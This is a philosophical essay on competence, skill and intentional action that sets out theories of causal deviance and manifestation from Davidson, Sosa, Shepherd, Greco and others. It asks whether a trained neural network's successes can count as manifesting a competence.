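# Competence, Skill and Action in Trained Neural Networks

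## Intentional action, luck and dispositions

A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably at something when one attempts it in suitable conditions. An archer has a competence for hitting targets, and a translator has one for turning German into English. Philosophers became interested in competence because people sometimes get what they want by luck, and it is surprisingly hard to say how those cases differ from ones in which they bring about the result themselves. Some philosophers, chief among them Ernest Sosa, hold that an outcome is something an agent does when it manifests the agent's competence. They developed this view for human beings, but it might also apply to neural networks, which are computer systems that get their abilities from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems answer questions, write software and win at Go, and people describe these successes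 in terms of skill. Whether those descriptions are literally true depends on what skill, attempt and action are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* distinguishes three kinds of doing: the activity of a fire that burns a log, that of ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird, and what human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call. A trained network does not obviously belong with any of these. This section begins with intentional human action because most of the theory concerns it.

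### The causal theory and its deviant cases

When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we take away the upward movement. If someone tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may rise in the same way, but the sleeper has not raised it. According to the causal theory of action, an event is an intentional action when a fitting mental state of the agent causes it. Donald Davidson, who gave the theory its modern form in 1963, took the cause to be a desire for some end together with a belief that the act would serve that end. Many later versions give the main role to an intention, because a person can spend months wanting clean teeth and knowing that dentists clean them without setting out for the dentist.

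Davidson argued that explaining an action by a reason requires causation, because people can have reasons for an action other than the ones they act on. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and also wants a bottle of cream soda, and believes that Gus the barber can supply either. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of his trip to Gus. If he went for the haircut, something must connect the trip to that pair rather than the other, and Davidson saw no possible connection except that the pair caused the trip. Opponents of the causal theory have had to explain the connection another way, and some appeal to what the agent would have done if one of the reasons had been missing.

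The theory also allows an event to be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as a single action that is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar.

On the theory as stated so far, a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states cause it. Davidson gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he would be if he relaxed his grip. Noticing this desire unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. A desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go have caused him to let go, but he neither chose to do so nor did it intentionally. This is an example of a deviant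 causal chain, in which a mental state causes the result it favours in the wrong way, so that the agent does not bring the result about intentionally.

A causal chain can also go astray between the bodily movement and its effect. In another of Davidson's examples, which he owed to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that trample the victim. The man acted, since he fired the gun on purpose, but he did not intentionally kill anyone. This is usually called secondary deviance. In primary deviance, as in the climber's case, the chain goes astray earlier, between the mental states and the opening of the hands, so there is no action at all.

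The natural repair is to require that the mental states cause the movement "in the right way". Davidson accepted this phrase but despaired of finding a more informative one. Suppose the climber's desire and belief must first produce a further desire to loosen his hold. His nerves could still intervene when the new desire forms or when it opens his hands, so both steps would also have to happen in the right way. In 1963 Davidson had thought it possible to describe the right way without circularity. Ten years later he no longer did, though he still believed that intentional actions have causes of this kind.

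Others have proposed answers. A promising one for the pig case is that a killing is intentional only if it roughly follows the agent's plan, and the gunman's plan did not involve pigs. The climber case is harder. One influential suggestion is to consider how the movement would have varied with the circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would use his fingers differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed that a safety latch still held the rope to his hips, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would open regardless.

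Christopher Peacocke devised a case in which this sort of sensitivity is present but something is still wrong. A neurophysiologist reads an intention from a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to her muscles so that her body makes exactly the movement she intended. Peacocke held that the movement is not her action because she is not its originator, and he proposed to exclude every causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this exclusion is arbitrary. If an assistant merely held together the wires connecting the patient's nerves, he too would be acting intentionally in the middle of the chain, yet her movements would seem to be her own doing. John Bishop tried to separate the two cases by asking whose brain receives the feedback about the movement. But the same paper points out that the neurophysiologist could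 pass the feedback on to the patient, and then Bishop's test no longer distinguishes the cases. Other people are also part of the causal history of a trained network's successes, though they mostly did their work before the network received the input.

No solution is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that critics have found similar problems in rival theories of action. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci recommends giving up the search for the right kind of cause. He argues that both of Davidson's cases are convincing because they involve a lack of control. The climber loses control of his grip, and nobody controls a herd of wild pigs. Di Nucci concludes that an account of action should start from control. He concedes that the intuition does not refute the causal theory by itself, since a causal theorist might explain control in causal terms. Sosa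 proposes that the outcome must manifest the agent's competence, which makes the problem one about dispositions.

### Dispositions, masks and mimics

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Its fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in how the glass would behave under certain conditions. The condition that sets off the disposition, here a blow, is its trigger. The inner structure that underlies it, here the arrangement of the molecules, is its seat. When the glass shatters from a blow, the shattering manifests the fragility. Many writers call the shattering itself "the manifestation", but the word is also needed for the relation between a disposition and an outcome that displays it, and Sosa's view depends on that relation.

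Naming a competence doesn't identify its seat, the internal basis of the competence. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) discuss an old complaint about a similar gap in explanations of how medicines work. It is informative to learn that a patient grew drowsy because her medicine was soporific, but saying that the medicine makes people drowsy because it is soporific explains next to nothing. A better explanation requires chemistry, such as the fact that the medicine is an opioid. Similarly, "It won because it is good at Go" can be informative, since it excludes luck, but it leaves open what being good at Go consists in for that player. Two players can share this disposition but differ internally, just as substances other than opioids can also make people sleepy.

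The simplest definition of a disposition is a conditional. A thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Masks and mimics are counterexamples to this definition. A mask blocks the outcome but leaves the disposition in place. For example, a glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, though it is as fragile as before. A mimic produces the outcome where the disposition is absent. In David Lewis's example, a Styrofoam dish is not fragile but would break if struck, because it makes a distinctive sound when struck and a man within earshot hates Styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears.

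Lewis's definition requires that the trigger and some inner property of the thing jointly cause the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that this does not obviously rule out counting the dish as fragile. The dish's microstructure gives it its sound, and the sound brings the hater, so an inner property of the dish is among the causes of its breaking. Lewis answered that a fragile thing must break through a certain direct and standard process, which sounds very much like "the right way" again. Manifestation therefore requires more than having the right property somewhere among the causes, and appealing to it may just relocate the problem of deviance rather than solve it.

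Philosophers also disagree about masks, such as packing that keeps a struck glass from breaking. Sungho Choi denies that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck, and says it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Friend and Kimpton-Nye reply that any vase might be protected in some way, so Choi's view implies either that no vase is disposed to break when struck, or that a wrapped vase and its unwrapped twin have different dispositions merely because of their surroundings. Their reply seems stronger for glasses. The choice is harder for networks, since a system that fails on an oddly worded question may have an ability that the wording masks, or may only ever have had a narrower ability tied to the usual wording.

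Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in C when it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific scenarios that count as C. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of these scenarios. This suits competence well, because a good archer sometimes misses. But the proposal requires weighing infinitely many scenarios against one another, and there is no obvious way to do that.

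### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. The computation depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that typically start out random and that training then adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the token that actually came next received probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. An algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process on more text. Imitation applies the same method to selected examples, such as good answers written by people or, for a Go network,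 expert players' moves. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs and receives a score based on, for example, the result of a game, whether a piece of software passes its tests, or which of two answers a person prefers. The algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A Go network can learn this way by playing against itself, without human examples.

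After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the network. The input changes, and for a language model it includes the conversation so far. In the vocabulary of dispositions, the weights are the seat of the network's dispositions, at least when taken together with the design that determines how the network uses them, and an input is the trigger.

A competence is a disposition to succeed at what one attempts. A disposition to give correct outputs is therefore not enough, since it is far from clear that a network attempts anything. Even if it does, a correct output might come about the way the Styrofoam dish breaks, through a process that only mimics skill. We therefore have to ask when, if ever, a trained network's success manifests a competence. We also have to ask whose competence it is, because the trainers (the people and organisations that choose a network's data, objective,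 feedback and design) are responsible for its weights.

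## Aptness: success that manifests competence

Sosa developed his account for knowledge before he applied it to action. In the early 1980s he started virtue epistemology, a movement that explains the merits of a belief by the merits of the believer, such as good eyesight or a reliable memory. He now treats beliefs as one kind of performance among many. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, his model applies to anything with an aim, whether someone intends the aim, as in ballet, or it comes from a function, as with a heartbeat.

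### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa's usual example is an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer exercises her competence in making it, and apt if its accuracy manifests that competence. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye with her eyes shut has made an accurate shot, but not an adroit one. If an expert aims well and a gust of wind blows the arrow off target, her shot is adroit but inaccurate. An apt shot must be both accurate and adroit, but having both properties doesn't guarantee that a shot is apt.

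Suppose an expert archer's arrow leaves the bow at the right speed and in the right direction. A gust blows it off course, a second gust happens to blow it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. The archer shot well and hit the target, but Sosa holds that she hit it by luck.

Sosa points out that the arrow would have missed if the archer's skill had not given it the right direction and speed, since the same two gusts would have carried a badly aimed arrow somewhere else. Her competence was therefore a necessary cause of her success. If the shot is still not apt, a success can depend causally on a competence without manifesting it.

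In *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, Greene argues that a success can be due to skill even when a lucky event is one of its main causes. If so, the role of luck in causing a success can't by itself explain why the second gust makes such a difference. In Greene's example, an expert poker player called Annie studies her opponent's betting and body language, concludes correctly that his hand is even weaker than hers, and calls his bet. With two cards to come, she loses only if the king of spades appears and no ace does, so she has a better than 95 per cent chance of winning. The king comes first, and then an ace saves her. The ace was lucky, but Greene thinks that Annie still won through skill. A king followed by an ace was one of the combinations that made up her 95 per cent, and it is hard to see why she should get less credit for it than for a two followed by a three. The order of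 the cards didn't matter either, since she would also have won if the ace had come before the king.

Greene also moves the archer into a tunnel. Two fans point into it from opposite sides, and the archer knows that each has a 10 per cent chance of coming on. She works out that she should shoot straight. There is an 81 per cent chance that neither fan will come on and a 1 per cent chance that both will, in which case their gusts will cancel out, so a well-placed straight shot has an 82 per cent chance of hitting. If both fans do come on and the arrow hits, the physical events are the same as in Sosa's case, but the hit no longer seems to be mere luck. Greene concludes that aptness depends on the possibilities the performer based the performance on. The ordinary archer presumably assumed that there would be no gusts, whereas the tunnel archer allowed for them. But if a dog catches the arrow,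 runs around with it and drops it on the target, the hit is not due to competence in archery, even if the archer had considered the dog, because archers are not expected to deal with dogs.

These cases do seem to refute the natural answer. It is less clear that aptness always depends on what the performer took into account, because Sosa's model is supposed to apply to eyes and hearts as well, and they take nothing into account. One could instead say that the tunnel archer has a competence for shooting in tunnels with fans, and that this competence covers the pair of gusts. The important question would then be which conditions a given competence covers.

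A performance can be apt even if it came close to failing. Suppose someone nearly drugged the archer before the competition, or a gust that would have ruined her shot nearly formed. Her shot is still apt, because it succeeded through her competence and nothing interfered. Greco describes a similar case from baseball in *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's 2021 book of the same name. A fielder gets full credit for a catch even if the floodlights could easily have failed while the ball was in the air. Sosa also recognises a higher grade, full aptness, which requires the performance to be guided by a competent judgement that it would be apt.

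### Action, perception and knowledge

Sosa extends this model to action in "Mind-World Relations". Hazlett (2015), in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, a commentary on that paper, describes its central claim as the view that action is "apt intention". An intention succeeds when what the agent intends comes about. It is apt when this success manifests the agent's competence to bring that about, and the agent has then done it intentionally. If the success doesn't manifest that competence, the intention only happened to come true.

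A waiter intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of dishes. The thought of it makes him so nervous that he staggers into the stack, and the dishes fall and startle the boss. The waiter's intention has caused what he intended, so the simple form of the causal theory implies that he knocked the dishes over intentionally. On Sosa's account he did not. The waiter presumably had the ordinary ability to knock over a stack of dishes, but he did not exercise it by staggering from nerves. His intention was accurate, so to speak, but neither adroit nor apt.

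Davidson's unnerved climber fails to act for the same reason. The man whose stray shot starts a stampede is more like the archer with the two gusts. He exercises an ability when he aims and fires, but his victim's death does not manifest a competence to kill people by shooting them. Sosa can therefore treat primary and secondary deviance alike. In both, the agent gets the intended result, but the result does not manifest a competence to produce it. The causal theorist looked for the right connection between a mental state and a movement. Sosa puts a competence between them, so we can also check whether the agent was exercising an ability to produce that kind of result.

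Sosa thinks perception has the same structure. According to Paul Grice's causal theory of perception, a person sees an object only if it causes their visual experience, and this theory also has to add that it does so "in the right way". Suppose a torch makes someone seem to see the sun. Even if the sun happens to be exactly where it appears to be, that person doesn't see it. For Sosa, to perceive is to have an apt perceptual experience, one that is accurate and whose accuracy manifests the competence of the person's visual system. The person doesn't have to intend anything, because the aim comes from what the visual system evolved to do.

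Knowledge, similarly, is apt belief. A belief is accurate if it is true, and adroit if the believer exercises intellectual competence in forming it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can be true and well justified without being knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from Linda Zagzebski. Mary looks into her living room, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man in the chair is his brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country. But her husband is also in the room, dozing in another chair where she cannot see him. Mary's bad luck was cancelled by good luck, as with the archer's two gusts. Her belief is true and she formed it competently, but its truth does not manifest her competence at recognising her husband.

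Duncan Pritchard objects that this makes knowledge too easy to get. Henry sees a real barn by the road and believes that it is a barn, not knowing that nearly all the other apparent barns in the area are fakes. Pritchard thinks that Henry's belief is true because of his good eyesight, so Sosa must say that Henry knows. Pritchard finds it obvious that Henry doesn't. Some philosophers reply that the belief is not apt, and others that Henry does know. In several experiments, people without philosophical training overwhelmingly said that the person in such cases had knowledge, which gives the second reply some support. That reply also fits the case of the archer who was nearly drugged, since both the archer and Henry could easily have failed, but nothing interfered with their actual performance.

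A performance can be apt without being good or worth doing. Hazlett's example is an apt intention to own a saucer of mud. Someone who competently acquires the mud has acted, but there is nothing good about this unless owning the mud is good in some way. Knocking over the dishes on purpose would also have been apt.

### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa defined a competence in 2007 as a disposition, with a basis in the agent, that would make success at least highly likely in "appropriately normal conditions". He has since divided competence into skill, shape and situation, which Greco illustrates with a driver. A good driver's skill is the lasting ability she keeps even while asleep. To drive well now, she must also be in good shape (awake and sober) and in a good situation, such as on a sound road in good weather. Sosa calls the combination of all three a complete competence.

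In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa distinguishes the parts of competence with the example of an archer whose turn has come in a competition. She has to shoot in whatever light and from whatever distance she is given (situation), and she cannot delay the shot to rest (shape) or to practise (skill).

In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling follow Sosa in separating sobriety from skill. They prefer this to saying that a drunk archer has lost his skill, because he only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas he needed years of training to become good. The relevant structures in his brain, nervous system and body remain stable while he is drunk, but he can't use them. In the vocabulary of dispositions, the seat of his skill is intact but the conditions for exercising it are missing.

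The division also helps with the dispute about whether a wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck. In the parallel case of a driver on sheet ice, Sosa can partly agree with each side, because the driver has kept her skill but temporarily lacks the complete competence. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso 2021) asks whether this makes competences intrinsic, depending only on what the agent is like, or extrinsic, depending also on the surroundings. The complete competence depends on the surroundings, since the driver loses it when the road freezes even though she hasn't changed.

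Competences come in degrees, but Sosa holds that a disposition to succeed must reach a threshold of reliability to count as one. The threshold need not be high. Buhr and colleagues give the example of an archer with a competence to hit the bull's-eye every second time. The norms of a domain also determine which combinations of skill, shape and situation matter, so not every disposition to succeed is a competence. We would not say that someone can drive if she can steer a car only across an empty airfield, even though she reliably succeeds there. But we still say that an ordinary motorist can drive, although she would crash on sheet ice.

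Sosa holds that communities settle by convention which conditions count as normal for driving, such as dry roads but not sheet ice, much as they settle what is polite. Few people could fully state the rules of etiquette or list the normal conditions for driving, but members of a community mostly agree about cases. In Hazlett's summary, the conventions are unarticulated and perhaps impossible to articulate. We have them because of our practical interests. We need to know whom to trust, praise or blame, and Sosa thinks that how we distinguish success through competence from mere luck greatly affects how well our lives go. For example, people drive mostly on roads, so it is useful to know who drives reliably there.

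This is plausible for driving and archery, which people have practised and judged for a long time. It is less helpful where there is no settled practice. In Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist stimulates a patient's nerves. Her movements may well manifest a competence of hers if he counts as part of her situation, like the road under the driver, but not if he counts as interference, like the second gust. Our conventions don't clearly settle which he is, and they might change if such arrangements became common. Neural networks pose a similar difficulty, because people have used them for a short time and for very different purposes, and may not yet agree on what conditions are normal for a network.

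### Has "the right way" returned under another name?

Davidson gave up on defining "the right way", but Sosa answers that a success comes from a competence in the right way when it manifests the competence. The obvious worry is that "manifests" just means "comes from in the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, who find it uninformative to define knowledge as believing the truth "because of" one's virtues when nobody has adequately explained the "because of". Hazlett notes that if the right way for a cause to produce an action is whichever way produces actions, the theory explains nothing. Philosophers who want to explain norms in terms of natural facts will also suspect that "right" hides a norm the theory leaves unexplained.

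Sosa tries to show that we already know the manifestation relation from other cases. When a fragile glass falls on a hard floor and shatters, the shattering manifests its fragility. Now suppose that someone who hates fragile things knows the glass is fragile, and zaps it with a ray gun at the instant it reaches the floor. The ray is powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell. The glass breaks because it is fragile, in the sense that he would have left it alone otherwise, but the breaking does not manifest its fragility.

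The zapper resembles Lewis's hater of Styrofoam, but this glass, unlike the dish, is fragile. It suffers the sort of impact that normally triggers fragility, it breaks at that moment, and its fragility is among the causes of its breaking. Even so, the breaking does not manifest the glass's fragility. Since the glass itself isn't carrying out any agent's intention, we seem able to recognise that manifestation is missing without first deciding what counts as an intentional action.

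Normal conditions help to settle which competences someone has, but they do not seem to settle whether a particular success manifests one. Hazlett reads Sosa as saying that a glass manifests its fragility when it shatters in normal conditions because it is disposed to shatter in them. A man with a ray gun is certainly abnormal, but conditions can be abnormal without making a success deviant. An archer who meets a freak crosswind, allows for it correctly and hits the target has made an excellent shot. Deviance can also occur when nothing outside the agent is unusual. The waiter's nerves, for example, are a fairly ordinary response to what he is planning. One could reply that nervous people are in bad shape, but many people do things on purpose while nervous. It matters whether the nerves took over, but saying so only repeats that the success came about in the wrong way.

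Sosa's bold reply is that manifestation is a primitive relation, which needs no definition because we grasp it directly and apply it to cases by intuition, as we do with the zapped glass. Every theory leaves some terms undefined, and this term is more respectable than one invented to save the theory of action, because we need it for glasses and medicines anyway. But the reply relies heavily on intuition. Greene's cases suggest that our first reactions follow whatever stands out in a story, such as the ace that saves Annie, and that they change when we look at the odds. The reply works best in familiar cases, where everyone already agrees and we hardly need it. If people disagree about Peacocke's patient or the archer in the tunnel, it gives them no way to find out who is right.

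The modest reply is that, even if nobody can say what manifestation is, we have learned that action, perception and knowledge all require the same relation between a success and a competence. Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, uses this relation to offer one solution to the problem of causal deviance for Davidson's theory of action, Grice's theory of perception and the account of knowledge as apt belief. If he is right, this is progress, because there is now one unexplained relation where there seemed to be several. Discoveries about it in one area should also apply to the others, just as the two gusts help to explain what is wrong with Mary's belief.

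However, the modest reply depends on the structure being the same, which *Are Abilities Dispositions?* challenges. Virtue epistemologists often argue from practical skills to knowledge. For example, they say that a success is worth more when we owe it to our abilities, and infer that knowledge is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. That inference needs a conception of ability that fits both practical skills and knowledge, and the paper argues that theirs does not fit practical abilities. If so, the success of Sosa's model with beliefs is weaker evidence that it is right about action.

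The modest reply is easier to defend but incomplete. On this reply, we look for a competence and ask whether the success manifests it, which is enough to deal with the waiter. But it gives us no way to decide cases like the archer's, where an agent exercises a competence and something odd happens before the success.

### One performance, several descriptions

Buhr and colleagues raise a different difficulty, about what we call apt. Sosa imagines a swimmer in the open sea who has no idea where the land is. He picks one of 360 directions at random, swims straight and reaches the shore. Sosa calls this apt to some extent because the guess was at least minimally competent, since the swimmer did not swim in circles. Buhr and colleagues find this puzzling, because aptness was supposed to exclude luck and the swimmer chose the right direction by sheer luck.

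Buhr and colleagues propose to describe the performance more carefully instead of adding a lower grade of aptness. The man swam well, and his swimming was apt, but his guess about where the land lay was not apt. Finding his way to land and swimming there, taken as a single performance, was not apt either, because he lacked the skill for the first part. They borrow this method from Sosa's own treatment of Simone, a pilot who trains in a simulator and cannot tell whether she is now in a real plane. How well she has done may depend on whether she intends to hit targets or to hit real enemy targets. They conclude that judgements of aptness vary with how we describe the performance.

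This is a good objection to the extra grade, but it need not undermine the rest of Sosa's account. Whether a performance is apt depends on the aim by which we judge it, and a person can have several aims at once. Davidson already treated intentional action similarly, as in his case of the switch and the burglar. If actions are apt intentions, we should expect the same of aptness.

This account leaves open which successes count as manifesting a narrower competence. Buhr and colleagues say that the swimmer still deserves credit for reaching the shore insofar as he manifested his competence at swimming. But the same reasoning would credit the archer with the bull's-eye, since she manifested her competence at releasing arrows and would have missed without it. If the two gusts make her hit a matter of luck, then the swimmer's lucky choice of direction makes his arrival a matter of luck too, and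 he can take credit only for swimming a long way in a straight line. Similarly, when a language model gives a correct date in a well-formed sentence, producing a grammatical sentence might manifest a competence even if getting the date right was luck.

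## Other accounts of the link between skill and success

Sosa leaves manifestation undefined. Other philosophers have tried to specify how an ability must be connected with a success, or have replaced manifestation with a different relation. Davidson's climber, whose nerves made him lose his grip on the rope, is a good test for each proposal.

### Whether the agent could do it again

When somebody does something surprising, we wonder whether they could do it again, and if they keep doing it we stop calling it luck. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) bases a theory of control on this reaction. Its example is Frankie, a bad batter who in practice hits the tee more often than the ball. A film convinces Frankie that he only needs to believe in himself, so he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused the result he intended, but he had very little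 control over it, because he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher or his muscles slightly more tired.

Shepherd treats control as always relative to a plan, which sets out a goal and the steps towards it. A plan-state is a mental state, such as an intention, that represents something as to be done and moves the agent towards doing it. It must belong to the agent, not just to a sub-system such as the early stages of vision. Shepherd measures control across a set of possible circumstances in which the plan-state helps to cause the agent's behaviour. The agent's degree of control is the proportion of those circumstances in which its behaviour matches the plan to a chosen level. Suppose Bill throws a dart in each of 100 such circumstances, always intending to hit the bull's-eye. He hits it 11 times and lands within five inches of it 82 times, so his degree of control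 is 0.11 for hitting the bull's-eye and 0.82 for landing within five inches of it.

These figures are informative only if the circumstances are well chosen. We must include enough circumstances that adding more would barely change the rate, and specify which features stay fixed and which vary. Shepherd doubts that there is one basic figure for how much control an agent has. An agent might score 0.8 across one set of circumstances and 0.26 across another, and an average would hide whatever explains the difference, such as stress or fatigue.

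Judging a particular success takes more care. Suppose Tormund is anxious but well rested. He does badly across a set of circumstances that holds his anxiety fixed, and well across a set that holds his energy fixed, so the two sets give conflicting verdicts on what he has just done. Shepherd's solution is to start from Tormund's actual circumstances, include every relevant feature of them, and consider how things might have varied from there. Behaviour is then non-deviantly caused if it meets three conditions:

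- It matches the plan to a degree that is normal for this agent across those circumstances.
- It came about through causal pathways that lead to that degree of match often enough when the agent takes them.
- The plan-state was among its causes.

Whether the climber's letting go was deviant depends on the second condition. Suppose he planned to let go. (If he only wished the weight gone, there may be no plan for his behaviour to match.) Fear can make hands clench or shake as well as open, so being nervous probably wouldn't often lead him to do what he planned. If it wouldn't, his letting go was deviant.

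This verdict doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. Wayne Wu had proposed one for human beings, who at any moment face many possible targets and responses. In his view, an agent exercises control when an intention directs attention to couple one target with one response. Shepherd objects that attention can also go wrong, so Wu has to require "appropriate" coupling, which assumes the distinction he wanted to explain. Agents and actions also vary so much that they are unlikely to all share one mechanism.

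Rare successes are hard to fit into Shepherd's conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds 4 per cent of the time, by the same route that usually leads to failure. Shepherd counts these successes as non-deviant and admits that they involve some luck. But his definition requires the route to lead to success "with sufficient frequency", and it is hard to see how a route that works one time in twenty-five meets that requirement.

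Agents who can hardly fail are a more serious problem for Shepherd's account. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin who intends to fall. The devil has made the angel's intentions produce random movements, but any movement will tip it off. Its plan is simply to make itself fall, and it always succeeds. Shepherd accepts that whatever the angel does is non-deviantly caused, because success is sometimes easy. The same reasoning would apply to a climber whose nerves always opened his hands when he intended to let go, and whose plan didn't specify how to do so. He would succeed reliably, yet his nerves would still seem to have taken over. Shepherd can reply that his aim is a useful concept of control, which may depart from ordinary intuitions. But the climber is a counterexample to the causal theory only because of an intuition, so this intuition is hard to dismiss.

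### Errors that reliably cancel

The archer's two gusts cancel out by coincidence. Lisa Miracchi considers cases where errors cancel reliably, which Shepherd calls systematic Gettierization. In Miracchi's example, Fred goes away for a month and, as a trick, tells George the opposite of whatever happens to him. George is supposed to pass the news on to Creola but, as a trick of his own, tells her the opposite of whatever Fred says. The two reversals cancel, so Creola, who trusts George in the normal way, reliably forms true beliefs about the trip. Miracchi holds that Creola exercises her competence to learn from what people tell her, and that this competence helps explain why her beliefs are true, but that she doesn't know how the trip is going.

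Shepherd adapts one of Sosa's cases to describe an action with the same structure. Robin, an accomplished archer, plays a game in which his friend tells him where a target is and he hits it. This time the target is round a bend. A wind Robin doesn't know about will push the arrow off course, and the arrow's tail will then graze a tree, which will put it back on course. In these circumstances, shooting as Robin does reliably hits the target.

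Sosa denies that such a hit manifests the archer's competence, relying on the same kind of intuition as in the zapped glass case. Shepherd thinks this intuition is about a different case. When we hear of tricks and strange winds, we imagine that Fred might slip up or that the wind might easily have swirled another way, in which case Creola and Robin would be lucky. But if things always work like this, the wind and the tree are part of how arrows get round that bend, and Robin hits the target intentionally. It doesn't matter that he can't see them or intervene, since many intentional actions depend on processes the agent can't observe or correct.

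Shepherd also traces the disagreement to Sosa's separation of skill from shape and situation. This separation makes it sound as if someone could have a skill apart from any circumstances, but Shepherd holds that we must specify some circumstances before we can say what an agent is disposed to do.

Shepherd seems right that a success isn't lucky merely because it came about indirectly. But it is less clear that reliability is enough to credit a success to skill. Suppose one Robin has practised at this bend for years, keeping the techniques that hit and dropping those that missed, so that the wind and the tree have shaped how he shoots there. Another Robin arrives for the first time and shoots as he would anywhere. Both would hit reliably in these circumstances, but the first Robin's hit seems to owe more to his skill. Shepherd's conditions don't distinguish the two, because they concern how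 the agent would perform across circumstances, not how it came to perform that way.

### What best explains the success

*Extending credit* (Ward, 2023) presents John Greco's original view, on which a success is skilful if the agent's skill is its salient cause. Which cause is salient depends on the interests of the people talking about the success. The climber's nerves are the salient cause of his letting go, so he gets no credit for it. The view also handles a case in which an angel redirects an archer's stray shot because the archer is so skilled. The archer's skill is a cause of the hit, but the angel is the salient cause, so the hit is not skilful.

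Ward replies with an example from basketball. If you give a team-mate a spectacular pass, your pass might be the salient cause of the basket, but your team-mate may still have made the shot skilfully. This extends an objection Jennifer Lackey made to Greco's account of knowledge. Someone who learns a fact from an informant can still know it, even though the informant may be the salient cause of their true belief.

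The example also shows why salience's dependence on interests is a problem. A coach reviewing the defence will mention the pass and a coach who trains shooters will mention the shot, even if they agree about everything that happened. If salience determined whether the shot was skilful, it would be skilful in one coach's conversation and not in the other's. Greco uses this flexibility to explain the case of Henry, who sees a real barn in an area full of fakes. If the context calls for the ability to tell barns from fakes, Greco denies that Henry knows. That is fairly plausible, since people apply the word "know" more strictly when more is at stake. It is much less plausible that whether a basketball player has shot skilfully depends on who is discussing the shot.

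Greco later revised the account so that an ability produces a success non-deviantly if it does so in a way we can regularly exploit for the relevant practical purposes. Ward objects that lightning can also kill deviantly, and that whether a death manifests lightning's killing power doesn't seem to depend on anyone's purposes. Another problem is that every deviant chain fits some description general enough to be useful. "She aimed, released the arrow and hit the target" is true both of the archer the angel helped and of archers who need no help.

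Ward's analysis of manifestation also appeals to explanation, but not to the interests of the people explaining. It concerns how the seat of a disposition makes the agent reliable. For example, an archer uses her experience of trajectories to choose an angle and a force, her poise and technique enable her to shoot that way, and the arrow takes the path she expected. A particular success is non-deviant if it came about through the type of causal chain that best explains the agent's reliability. The best explanation must cover all the circumstances in which the agent has the disposition and otherwise be as informative as possible. A chain that includes an angel is too narrow, because the archer is also reliable when no angels are present. A chain in which she merely aims, releases and hits is not informative enough.

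On this analysis, the climber's success is deviant, because people's reliable ability to let go of ropes comes from control over their fingers, and nervousness plays no part in it. The success of the climber whose nervousness always opens his hands is also deviant, provided that the ability in question is one he also has when he is calm.

That proviso is important, and Ward admits that the analysis doesn't specify the circumstances in which an agent must be reliable to count as skilled. Whether Robin's hit was deviant depends on which circumstances we consider. The wind and the tree play no part in the best explanation of his general reliability as an archer, so his hit was deviant relative to that skill. But they are essential to any good explanation of why he reliably hits targets round this bend. Sosa and Shepherd may disagree about Robin partly because they have different abilities in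 mind.

### Desires and reasons

John Hyman's account is about desire rather than ability. He holds that a desire is a disposition, which purposive behaviour manifests. Alvarez writes in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* that the most common view today is that desires explain actions in the way dispositions explain their manifestations. This view lets philosophers treat such explanations as causal, since they generally regard dispositions as causal conditions of their manifestations.

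Hyman compares deviant actions to the case of a man who takes a sleep-inducing drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes and knocks himself unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not in the way such drugs are supposed to. Similarly, the climber's desire causes him to let go, but his letting go does not manifest the desire. Hyman seems to agree with Davidson that nobody can specify the right way for a desire to cause an action, but he denies that we must do so before we can defend causal explanations of action. According to Shepherd, Hyman thinks the problem comes from a Humean theory of causation, which does without real powers, and disappears once we accept that things have powers and dispositions.

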